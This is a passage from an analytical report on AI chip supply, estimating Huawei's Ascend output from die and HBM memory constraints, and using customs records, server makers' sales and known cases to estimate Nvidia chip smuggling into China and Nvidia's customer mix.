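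The two figures are consistent. Each die measures about 665 mm², so a wafer has room for about 77. If three-quarters of the dies worked, 2.9 million working dies would take about 50,000 wafers, at $10,000 each. That price is half what Epoch assumes for TSMC's much more advanced 3 nm wafers.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs. For 2025 they forecast 805,000, made up of 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs. Together, these chips contain about 2 million dies. If 80% of packages worked, Huawei needed about 2.5 million dies, all of which could have come from the TSMC stock. Huawei's output through 2025 is therefore very weak evidence of how many dies SMIC can make.

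For SMIC, the model starts from total capacity for 7 nm and better processes: 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Patel and colleagues claim that a single-digit percentage of this would be enough for more than a million Ascend dies. With invented but cautious inputs, the claim holds up:

- 5% of 60,000 wafers is 3,000 a month, or 36,000 a year.
- At 77 dies each, they have room for 2.8 million dies.
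- If 40% work, SMIC gets 1.1 million.

If only 20% worked, SMIC would need to use about 9% of its capacity to make a million.

Some of the article's other figures are less reliable. It claims that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of dies, but that many wafers can hold only about 1.5 million, even if none fail. It also gives two figures for how many Ascends Huawei could have made in 2025 with unlimited memory, almost 1.5 million and 1.175 million. Both are well above 805,000, so in this model the supply of dies did not limit production.

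### The memory limit

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks of HBM directly and that other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. At eight stacks per chip:

13 million ÷ 8 = about 1.6 million 910Cs

This is an upper limit, because other Chinese companies took some of the memory and Huawei lost some in packaging. Epoch AI allows for both when it estimates how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

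- 13 million stacks × 16 gigabytes = 208 million gigabytes
- 80% of that for Huawei = 166 million
- minus 122 million for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs made in late 2024 and 2025, at a packaging yield of 80%
- leaves about 45 million gigabytes, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses

The result is very sensitive to Huawei's assumed 80% share. A 70% share would leave enough memory for only 150,000 910Cs, while a 90% share would leave enough for 410,000. The estimates for the two years are also linked. If Huawei made 100,000 fewer 910Cs in 2025 than Epoch assumes, it had memory left for 100,000 more in 2026.

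Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. After that, Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which they thought could produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs. They therefore forecast that Huawei's output would fall in 2026, even though SMIC could make enough dies that year for over 5 million chips.

### What teardowns add

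TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had completed its first analyses of a 910C. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), the firm found that TSMC had made the logic dies and that the memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* also reports the finding. The finding is strong evidence that Huawei was using stockpiled foreign parts, which it had no reason to admit.

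One teardown can't show how common those parts are. If half of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies, a random chip would have a 50% chance of containing TSMC's. Five random chips would all contain TSMC dies only about 3% of the time, so a handful of teardowns would be much more informative than one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C. The teardown is consistent with that but doesn't establish it.

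Analysts have also taken apart phone chips to study SMIC's newest process, N+3, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to use for its next AI chip, the Ascend 950. After one such teardown, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that yields would be too low for N+3 to be viable for data-centre chips.

The size of the die matters a great deal here. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies without one shrinks exponentially as the area grows. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 mm² and an assumed yield of 70%. Applying the same defect rate to Ascend dies gives:

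| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 mm² | 440 | 70% | 308 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 77 | 18% | 14 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 137 | 35% | 48 |

Huawei gave the 950 two dies of about 400 mm² instead of two of 665 mm², which Epoch thinks was probably to improve yield. In this example, the smaller dies give Huawei about 3.5 times as many working dies per wafer. A million 950s would still take only about 7% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026, allowing for packaging losses. Such low yields would make the chips expensive, but they wouldn't prevent SMIC from making a million unless it had very little N+3 equipment.

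### Four figures for 2025

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). In September, Bloomberg reported a figure of about 300,000 for the 910C alone, in an article that Gulf News carried as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Epoch AI cites the research firm Bernstein's estimate of 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs.

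The table converts each estimate into dies, memory and computing power. For computing power, it counts a 910C as 0.77 of an H100 and a 910B as 0.35, in line with Epoch AI's totals. The figures for Bloomberg's estimate are based on the assumption that Huawei used any dies left over from the 910C to make 910Bs, and those for the Commerce Department's estimate on the assumption that every chip was a 910C.

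| Source | 910C | 910B | Dies | HBM stacks | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 653,000 | 152,000 | 1.46 million | 5.8 million | 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 1.05 million | 4.2 million | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | 300,000 | up to 400,000 | up to 1 million | up to 4 million | up to 370,000 |
| Commerce Department | 200,000 | none | 0.4 million | 1.6 million | 150,000 |

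Converting to dies removes most of the disagreement between Bloomberg and Bernstein. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei would have up to 1 million dies in 2025. The 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of them, leaving enough for 400,000 910Bs. That makes 700,000 chips, the same total as Bernstein's. Patel and colleagues' total is only 15% higher, but they count almost twice as many 910Cs as Bernstein does, so their estimate of computing power is about 40% higher.

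The Commerce Department's figure is much harder to reconcile with the others. If Kessler meant dies, 200,000 would be enough for only 100,000 910Cs, which would widen the gap. Epoch AI suggests the figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. But CXMT had shipped very little HBM by September 2025, so far fewer than 200,000 910Cs should have been made entirely in China.

A narrower explanation works better. Kessler may have been counting only chips with SMIC dies, wherever their memory came from. At 14 working dies per wafer, 400,000 dies would take about 2,400 wafers a month, or 5% of SMIC's advanced capacity. His wording gives this some support, as *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". Capacity is normally at least as high as output, so his figure is consistent with the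 others only if it excludes the dies Huawei already had. The quotation doesn't mention excluding them.

Another possibility is that Kessler meant sales. According to Bloomberg's sources, Huawei told customers it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year and had reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects. That sales figure matches Kessler's number, but he was talking about production, and Huawei's own use would account for only about 100,000 of the missing chips. His forecast may also have been too low, because he made it in June and Bloomberg's sources said output improved meaningfully over the summer.

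The memory stock is another reason to doubt that 200,000 was Huawei's total output. At that output, Huawei would have finished 2025 with more than half of its HBM unused, even though Chinese officials were asking Washington to relax the HBM controls. A packaging shortage could explain the unused memory, since Bloomberg's sources said that joining the 910C's two dies was difficult, but a total of 700,000–800,000 fits the evidence better. The number of 910Cs is less certain and could be anywhere from 300,000 to 650,000.

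Epoch AI's best estimate is 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 910Bs. Epoch chose it mainly because SemiAnalysis's work was the most detailed, so the estimate adds little independent support for the top of that range.

### Who benefits from which number

The Commerce Department administers the export controls, and a low production estimate for Huawei suggests that they work. But Kessler also warned Congress that China was catching up quickly. By December 2025, the administration was defending a different policy, its decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) attributes that decision partly to the view that Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials now believed Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026.

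The new figure was at least ten times the one Kessler had given for 2025. It contradicts the memory estimates, because 2 million 910Cs would need 16 million HBM stacks, more than China's stockpile. The officials may have estimated how many dies SMIC could make and ignored memory, as Patel and colleagues do to reach over 5 million.

Opponents of the H200 sales had their own reasons to prefer low figures. The House Select Committee on China questioned whether China could produce the 910C at scale without TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argued for keeping the controls, used 400,000 910Cs as its middle estimate for 2025. It also attributed an estimate of 200,000–300,000 finished chips to SemiAnalysis. That range is about a third of the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues had published three months earlier, and looks more like their 2026 forecast based on memory from CXMT.

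That mistake did little to weaken the Council's argument, because the Council also tested a scenario in which Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would be only about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026.

Patel and colleagues want tighter controls on memory, and a model in which memory is the bottleneck supports their case. But they show enough of their inputs for others to check the arithmetic, and others can't do that with either of the government's figures.

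### Huawei's plans for 2026

Bloomberg's September 2025 report said that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and to raise output to as many as 1.6 million dies. Huawei was also aiming for 100,000 units of a new chip with four dies. Those two products account for all the dies:

600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4 = 1.6 million

So the plan was for 700,000 chips, about the same number as in 2025 but with up to 60% more dies. An analyst who read the 1.6 million as chips would get more than double the true figure. The total also included dies already in Huawei's stock and relied on Huawei's own yield estimates, so it wasn't a forecast of SMIC's output.

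Huawei then brought out the Ascend 950 in two versions. The 950PR is for the first stage of inference, when the chip processes the user's input, and the 950DT is for generating the output, which needs faster memory. Epoch AI cites press reports that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and planned for 750,000 of them to be 950PRs.

Epoch's median estimate is also 1.5 million. To get there, it assigns each version a source of memory. The last column here uses Epoch's conversion, in which a 950 counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8:

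| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with under 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch's intervals, Huawei's computing power reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. Epoch thinks the gap in actual use is probably wider because Huawei's software is less mature.

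### The assumption about the 950PR's memory

Half of the chips in Epoch's estimate depend on the assumption that the 950PR doesn't need HBM. Epoch thinks the chip probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities. If the 950PR did need HBM and Huawei had no extra supply, the estimate would fall to about 750,000 chips and 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output.

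Huawei announced that the 950PR would have in-house HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*, and later reports relayed by TrendForce also call the memory self-developed HBM. However, Epoch points out that the 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, and that the memory in a purported photograph sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The chip also entered mass production in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM.

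The quantities also support Epoch's view. Each 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, so 750,000 of them would contain 96 million gigabytes. The 2 million HBM stacks that Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce in 2026 would hold about 32 million gigabytes. If the 950PR does use ordinary HBM, either CXMT is producing several times more than they expected or Huawei can't be making 750,000 of the chips. A teardown could show which kind of memory the chip uses.

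This also explains why SemiAnalysis forecast a fall in Huawei's output and Epoch forecasts a rise. The other chips in Epoch's forecast total 750,000, within Patel and colleagues' limit of under a million. Patel and colleagues also considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for the leading language models.

### Production delays and smuggled memory

The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's figures for the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month in 2026. It assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate at the end of 2026 and that it takes five months to get from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. Chips finished in 2026 would then use HBM from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026.

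If CXMT increased production steadily from zero in August 2025, it would have started about 100,000 HBM wafers in that period, compared with 360,000 at a constant 30,000 a month for a full year. Epoch reports that the two timing assumptions together reduce its estimate by three quarters. A similar delay applies to logic dies, so any capacity that SMIC adds late in 2026 will mostly affect output in 2027.

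Smuggling is the most speculative part of the estimate. Patel and colleagues accuse two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, of supplying HBM to China inside non-functional chips. Epoch treats unusually high revenue at the two companies as sales of smuggled HBM, divides it by $15 a gigabyte and assigns 80% of the result to Huawei. It estimates that HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, which implies about $450 million in suspicious revenue. Some of that revenue could have come from legitimate sales, and it wouldn't include smuggling through other companies.

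Without smuggled memory, Epoch's total for 2026 would fall to about 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of Nvidia's output. With Chinese HBM alone, it would be about 120,000, or 0.5%. Epoch expects the share possible with Chinese HBM alone to rise only to about 1% by 2028. Between 2026 and 2028, CXMT's growing output narrows Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM from 73-fold to 11-fold, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold.

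### Statements from the second half of 2026

Kessler gave no new figure for Huawei's production in his July 2026 written testimony to Congress, *FY27 BIS Budget*. In October, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said Ascend chips were now outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that the claim rests on Huawei's own estimate and came without sales figures.

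Little can be inferred about Huawei's volume from Xu's claim, because Nvidia was selling so little in China. ServerNews reports that new H200 shipments there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89.0 billion data-centre revenue in its second quarter. At $22,000 each, the low end of the 2025 price range, that is at most about 40,000 chips. Huawei could have outsold Nvidia that quarter even at the Commerce Department's rate of 200,000 chips a year. Xu also said that Huawei couldn't make enough chips to meet demand in China. That is consistent with a shortage of parts but doesn't show which part was scarce.

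SMIC's results can't be converted into a number of Ascend chips either. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* reports record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with factories running close to full capacity. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, credited unexpectedly strong demand for AI-related products such as power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, none of which are AI processors.

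## Customs records, server makers' sales and smuggled chips

Nvidia's revenue shows roughly how many chips it sold, but not which countries they ended up in. Customs records can help, because TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan and most of the data centres that use them are elsewhere.

### From a customs value to a chip count

A customs record gives a product code, a value, the countries of origin and destination, and sometimes a weight or a number of items. The first six digits of the code come from the Harmonized System, a classification that nearly all countries share and that has no code for AI chips. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) tracks AI-related trade through three broader codes: 8471.50 (processing units, including servers), 8471.80 (other computer units) and 8473.30 (computer parts). Totals for these codes can overstate that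 trade because they include ordinary computer equipment, or understate it because some AI products fall under other codes.

The conversion from value to chips is simple:

chips = export value ÷ price per server × chips per server

From May to July 2025, Taiwan recorded $13.45 billion of exports to the United States under 8471.50. Suppose these were all racks of 72 B200s at $3.35 million each, the middle of SemiAnalysis's price range:

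- $13.45 billion ÷ $3.35 million = about 4,000 racks
- 4,000 racks × 72 = about 289,000 chips

If they were all eight-chip H100 servers at $272,000 each, the same exports would contain about 396,000 chips.

Some of the goods were not AI servers. One way to correct for this is to subtract the value of the trade before the AI boom. Taiwan's exports to the US under this code averaged $0.24 billion a month in the first half of 2023, and subtracting that amount lowers the counts by about 5%. The correction is too small if trade in ordinary servers has grown since then.

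Weight can also help separate AI servers from ordinary ones. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg and is worth roughly $2,100 a kilogram. Suppose an ordinary server is worth $400 a kilogram, and a country imports 100 tonnes of servers for $100 million, or $1,000 a kilogram. AI servers must then make up about 35% of the weight, which is 270 servers with about 2,200 chips. An analyst who treated the whole $100 million as AI servers would get 2,900 chips.

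### The same goods under different codes

American customs records of imports from Taiwan should match Taiwan's records of exports to the United States. The Federal Reserve published both series, and adding up the months gives these totals, in billions of dollars:

| Code | Taiwan's records, 2024 | US records, 2024 | Taiwan's records, May–July 2025 | US records, May–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
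| 8471.50 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 13.5 | 21.6 |
| 8471.80 | 31.8 | 6.7 | 14.5 | 2.5 |
| 8473.30 | 6.8 | 25.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| Total | 54.5 | 47.6 | 35.0 | 34.1 |

In 2024, Taiwanese and American trade figures for customs code 8471.50 matched almost exactly, but much of what Taiwan classed as "other units" probably entered the United States as "parts". By mid-2025 the figures for 8471.50 no longer matched either. Repeating the rack calculation with the American figure gives 464,000 chips instead of 289,000.

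The totals for all three codes are much closer, so they are safer to use than any single code. But they include more ordinary equipment, and the price of a complete server doesn't apply to a shipment of parts.

A newer American tariff may eventually produce better data. According to Consilium Law, a legal website, it applies only to advanced AI chips within the same three codes, defined by their performance. Importers who claim an exemption, for example for chips going into American data centres, must enter a separate code. If the government publishes totals for those codes, analysts will have much less ordinary equipment to subtract.

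### Goods that cross several borders

Customs offices record a chip each time it crosses a border. If a board with eight H100s worth $195,000 goes from Taiwan to Mexico, and a $272,000 server containing it then goes to the United States, world trade figures rise by $467,000 for one server. This route matters because Mexico supplies roughly a quarter of American imports of AI-related goods, according to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*, though that figure includes cooling and electrical equipment. Figures for direct exports from Taiwan to the United States leave out the servers that come through Mexico, and world trade totals count their chips twice. Subtracting each country's exports from its imports solves both problems.

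Hong Kong's trade figures are similarly hard to interpret. The combined imports of China and Hong Kong under the three codes rose from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March, just before the American government restricted the H20. Nvidia sold only $4.6 billion of H20s from February to April, so they don't explain the whole increase. The rest probably includes other equipment, and goods counted twice because Hong Kong imported them and then sent them on to the mainland.

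Customs records are therefore better for dividing a known total among countries than for estimating the total. If an analyst's assumed price per server is 20% too low for every country, every country's count is 25% too high, but the shares don't change. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that combines customs records with figures for domestic production. By its estimate, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

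### Billed in Singapore, shipped elsewhere

Nvidia publishes its revenue by country, but these figures are a misleading guide to where its chips are. In the financial year to January 2025, Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue, or nearly $24 billion. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, call this Nvidia's "exports to Singapore" and argue that the region was unlikely to need so many chips.

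But the 18% is the share of revenue that Nvidia billed to Singapore. According to its annual report, customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing and nearly always take delivery somewhere else, and shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue. At $30,000 a chip, the revenue billed to Singapore would equal about 790,000 chips, while shipments there would equal at most 87,000.

The billing figure isn't evidence of where the chips are, and Grunewald and Fist don't use it in their numerical model. It doesn't show that the chips went to legitimate users either. Singapore has charged three people with fraud over $390 million of servers that went on to Malaysia.

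A shipping destination is better evidence, but the chips may be shipped on from there. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to Taiwanese data. At $34,000–46,500 per chip, the price range in the worked example above, that would be 139,000 to 190,000 chips. Some may have stayed in Malaysia, where companies were building data centres, but the data can't show how many.

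Even the value of recorded trade is uncertain. TrendForce puts Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 at $2.40 billion, while Tom's Hardware puts them at $1.87 billion. Both attribute their figures to Taiwan's trade administration, so the difference may come from a revision or a different selection of product codes.

### Monthly sales of Taiwan's server makers

Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn assemble a large share of the world's AI servers. All four are listed in Taiwan, so they publish their revenue monthly. An analyst can see their July sales in early August, while Nvidia doesn't report a quarter that ends in July until late August. The monthly figures also cover the companies' factories in Mexico and the United States, whose output doesn't appear in Taiwan's export data.

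It is hard to convert this revenue into chips, because a server maker may either buy the chips and sell a complete server, or assemble a server around chips that the customer has already bought. In the first case its revenue includes the chips, and in the second it doesn't. SemiAnalysis's H100 prices show how much this matters:

| Arrangement | Revenue per server | Servers per $1 billion | Chips per $1 billion |
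|---|---|---|---|
| Maker buys the chips | $272,000 | 3,700 | 29,000 |
| Customer supplies the chips | $77,000 | 13,000 | 104,000 |

If a server maker moved all its work from the first arrangement to the second, its revenue would fall by 72% without any change in the number of servers. The opposite move would sharply increase revenue, again without any change in the number of servers. The monthly announcements don't normally give the split between the two arrangements.

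Server makers' revenue totals include products other than AI servers. Foxconn assembles iPhones and Quanta makes laptops, so a strong month may have nothing to do with AI. Wiwynn is a Wistron subsidiary, and Wistron's consolidated revenue already includes its sales, so adding the two companies' revenue counts Wiwynn's sales twice. Adding revenue across companies also double counts boards that one company makes and sells to another that builds the racks.

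These monthly sales figures are most useful as an early sign of a change in direction, especially when they come from a company like Wiwynn that makes little besides servers. Nvidia's results come later but are a better basis for estimating the number of chips.

### Smuggling estimates from the number of sellers

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling chips into China hardly affects estimates of the world total, because Nvidia has already recorded the sale, but it increases the number China has.

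Grunewald and Fist estimated how many chips smugglers brought into China in 2024. They modelled two routes, with a range for each input:

- **Small sellers:** 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 17 to 1,000 chips a month.
- **Cloud companies:** 1 to 10 companies in South and Southeast Asia, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them.

The geometric means of the ranges give rough estimates of 118,000 chips a year for the first route (75 sellers × about 1,560 chips each) and 63,000 for the second. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that only the first route operated on a large scale, a 20% chance that both did, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. Their simulation gave a median of about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

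The most important assumption is the number of chips per seller. News reports implied an average of only about 200 a year, or 15,000 for 75 sellers. Grunewald and Fist used much higher values because journalists had also found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and larger operations might have escaped notice. That is a reasonable argument for a wide range, but the median then depends mostly on judgement about unreported sales.

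They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for individual cards. At the average stock of 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, the total would be about 98,000 chips. But only some sellers gave a stock figure, and the authors call the data "patchy and likely unreliable". They say the evidence "strongly suggests" that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, which is a stronger claim than their own range supports.

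### Smuggling estimates from known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts instead from indictments and press investigations. The cases from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, but two of them account for nearly 90% of the computing power:

- American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers reached China, but Epoch reads other passages as alleging that at least half of all the chips did.
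- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch counts the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has shown that they are in China.

Counting only the $510 million from the first case and nothing from the second would reduce the total to about 60,000. Most of the remaining cases are also unproven.

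Epoch then adjusts for weak allegations and undetected smuggling. The calculation can be approximated by counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all the others, which makes about 192,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000. The final step is to divide by the share of smuggling that comes to light:

| Share detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
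|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% (Epoch AI's median) | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate alone could account for nearly all of that range. No one has measured this rate for chips, and Epoch based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

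Epoch's second simulation multiplied the number of sellers by sales per seller, much as CNAS had done, and got a median of 700,000. Epoch averaged the two simulations to get its headline figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is probably too narrow because both simulations use some of the same cases, so their errors aren't independent.

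### Smuggling estimates from trade gaps

Epoch AI found in trade records that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of server exports to China. It describes the $3.2 billion difference as consistent with smuggling.

Dividing the gap by the prices in the known cases gives an estimate of the number of chips. Those prices were about $25,000 per H100-equivalent for H100s and $15,000–18,000 for the two large cases, which involved many newer chips, so the gap corresponds to roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. If importers declared black-market prices, which Epoch says can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, the estimate falls to 65,000 to 140,000.

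Part of the gap may have causes other than smuggling. Taiwanese and US figures for a single customs code differed by $25 billion in 2024, with no suggestion of smuggling. China may also record Malaysia as the origin of servers that Malaysia recorded as exports to Hong Kong. But the method misses chips that came through other countries or that importers declared as something else.

The estimates cover different things, so they shouldn't be added together:

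| Estimate | What it covers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Trade gap | Servers from Malaysia, 2024–2025 | 65,000–210,000 |
| Known cases | Public allegations, 2024–2025 | 60,000–282,000 |
| Grunewald and Fist | All smuggling, 2024 only | 103,000 |
| ChinaTalk | All smuggling through 2025 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | All smuggling through 2025 | 660,000 |

The first two rows may include many of the same chips, since Megaspeed's data centres were in Malaysia. They suggest that smugglers moved at least tens of thousands of H100-equivalents and probably more than 100,000. Much higher estimates depend on assumptions about undetected smuggling. The last three rows are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed parts of the CNAS model.

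C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found far smaller numbers because it counted only chips that documents and trade data explicitly named. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that six months of Chinese purchasing records yielded 56 chips worth $1.7 million, and shipping records from 2022 to 2025 yielded chips worth $13.4 million. Some of the shipping records lacked the weight or freight cost an analyst would need to check the declared values. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

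The share of China's computing power that came from smuggling also depends on the estimate of the total. Epoch puts the share at roughly a third. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about 24% of that, but ChinaTalk's total includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet.

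### Nvidia's objections and new official records

In response to reports of smuggling, Nvidia has said that it insists its customers and partners "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions" and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". The second point has some merit, since widespread smuggling could lead the American government to extend its controls to more countries. But Nvidia earns the same revenue from a chip wherever it ends up, and neither statement includes an estimate of how many chips are smuggled. If Nvidia published the results of its own site inspections, like the ones that found 86,000 chips at Megaspeed, they would be better evidence than any of the models.

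The American government will soon have better records too. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Officials should then be able to see who is buying chips for these countries instead of inferring it from broad product codes, but outside analysts will benefit only if the department publishes the totals.

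## From chips sold to owners, users and running machines

To get from the number of chips sold to what the chips do, analysts divide the chips among owners, work out which companies use them, and estimate how many are running.

### Direct and indirect customers

When Dell buys chips from Nvidia and sells the finished servers to Microsoft, Dell is Nvidia's direct customer and Microsoft an indirect one. Most of the large customers whose revenue shares Nvidia discloses are direct customers, so the shares are a poor guide to who ends up with the chips. For example, about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers based in Taiwan, a lot of it probably from Foxconn. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from those customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. As Epoch AI points out, Nvidia estimates indirect sales from purchase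 orders, product specifications and internal data, so these figures are less reliable than its audited revenue.

Nvidia has also said several times that large cloud companies make up about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI assumes this includes indirect sales, because so much hardware goes through server makers that the cloud companies could hardly reach half through direct purchases alone. The group varies with Nvidia's wording, and Epoch reads "large cloud service providers" as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" as those four plus Meta.

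In May 2026 Nvidia (2026) introduced a "Hyperscale" category, which covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and it published figures for past quarters too. Three months later it reclassified some revenue and the past figures changed. The table compares what Nvidia said at the time with the shares calculated from each version:

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's statement at the time | Hyperscale share, May 2026 version | Hyperscale share, August 2026 version |
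|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud providers: roughly 45% | 40% | 51% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud providers: about 50% | 54% | 56% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud providers: just under 50% | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud providers: about 50% | 58% | 59% |
| January 2026 | Five largest, including Meta: slightly over 50% | 54% | 68% |

In the version Nvidia published in May, the Hyperscale share is below the cloud providers' share in two quarters, which can't be right if Hyperscale includes those providers. The August version fits the first four statements better, but not the last. Either Hyperscale now includes companies beyond the top five, or Nvidia's earlier estimate was too low.

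The revision moved about $18 billion into Hyperscale for the year to January 2026, enough to buy roughly 400,000 B200s after subtracting networking. It also affects growth rates. Tom's Hardware reports that Hyperscale revenue rose 71% on the year to $60.1 billion in the quarter to October 2026. An analyst using the May version of the year-earlier figure would calculate growth of 98%.

Hyperscale customers made up 56% of data-centre revenue in that quarter. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had said that other customers, such as smaller cloud companies and government-backed projects, would make up roughly half (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). These other customers' chips are much harder to assign to particular owners.

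### Dividing the half among five companies

For individual companies, Epoch AI starts with the research firm Omdia's estimates of 2024 chip counts and Bloomberg analysts' estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue.

| Company | Omdia: chips bought in 2024 | Omdia, as a share of total revenue | Bloomberg: share of total revenue | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: same, 2025 |
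|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 18% | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 8.4% | 9.3% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.4% | 7.5% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 169,000 | 6.3% | 5.6% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 4.7% | not given | 5% | 7–8% |

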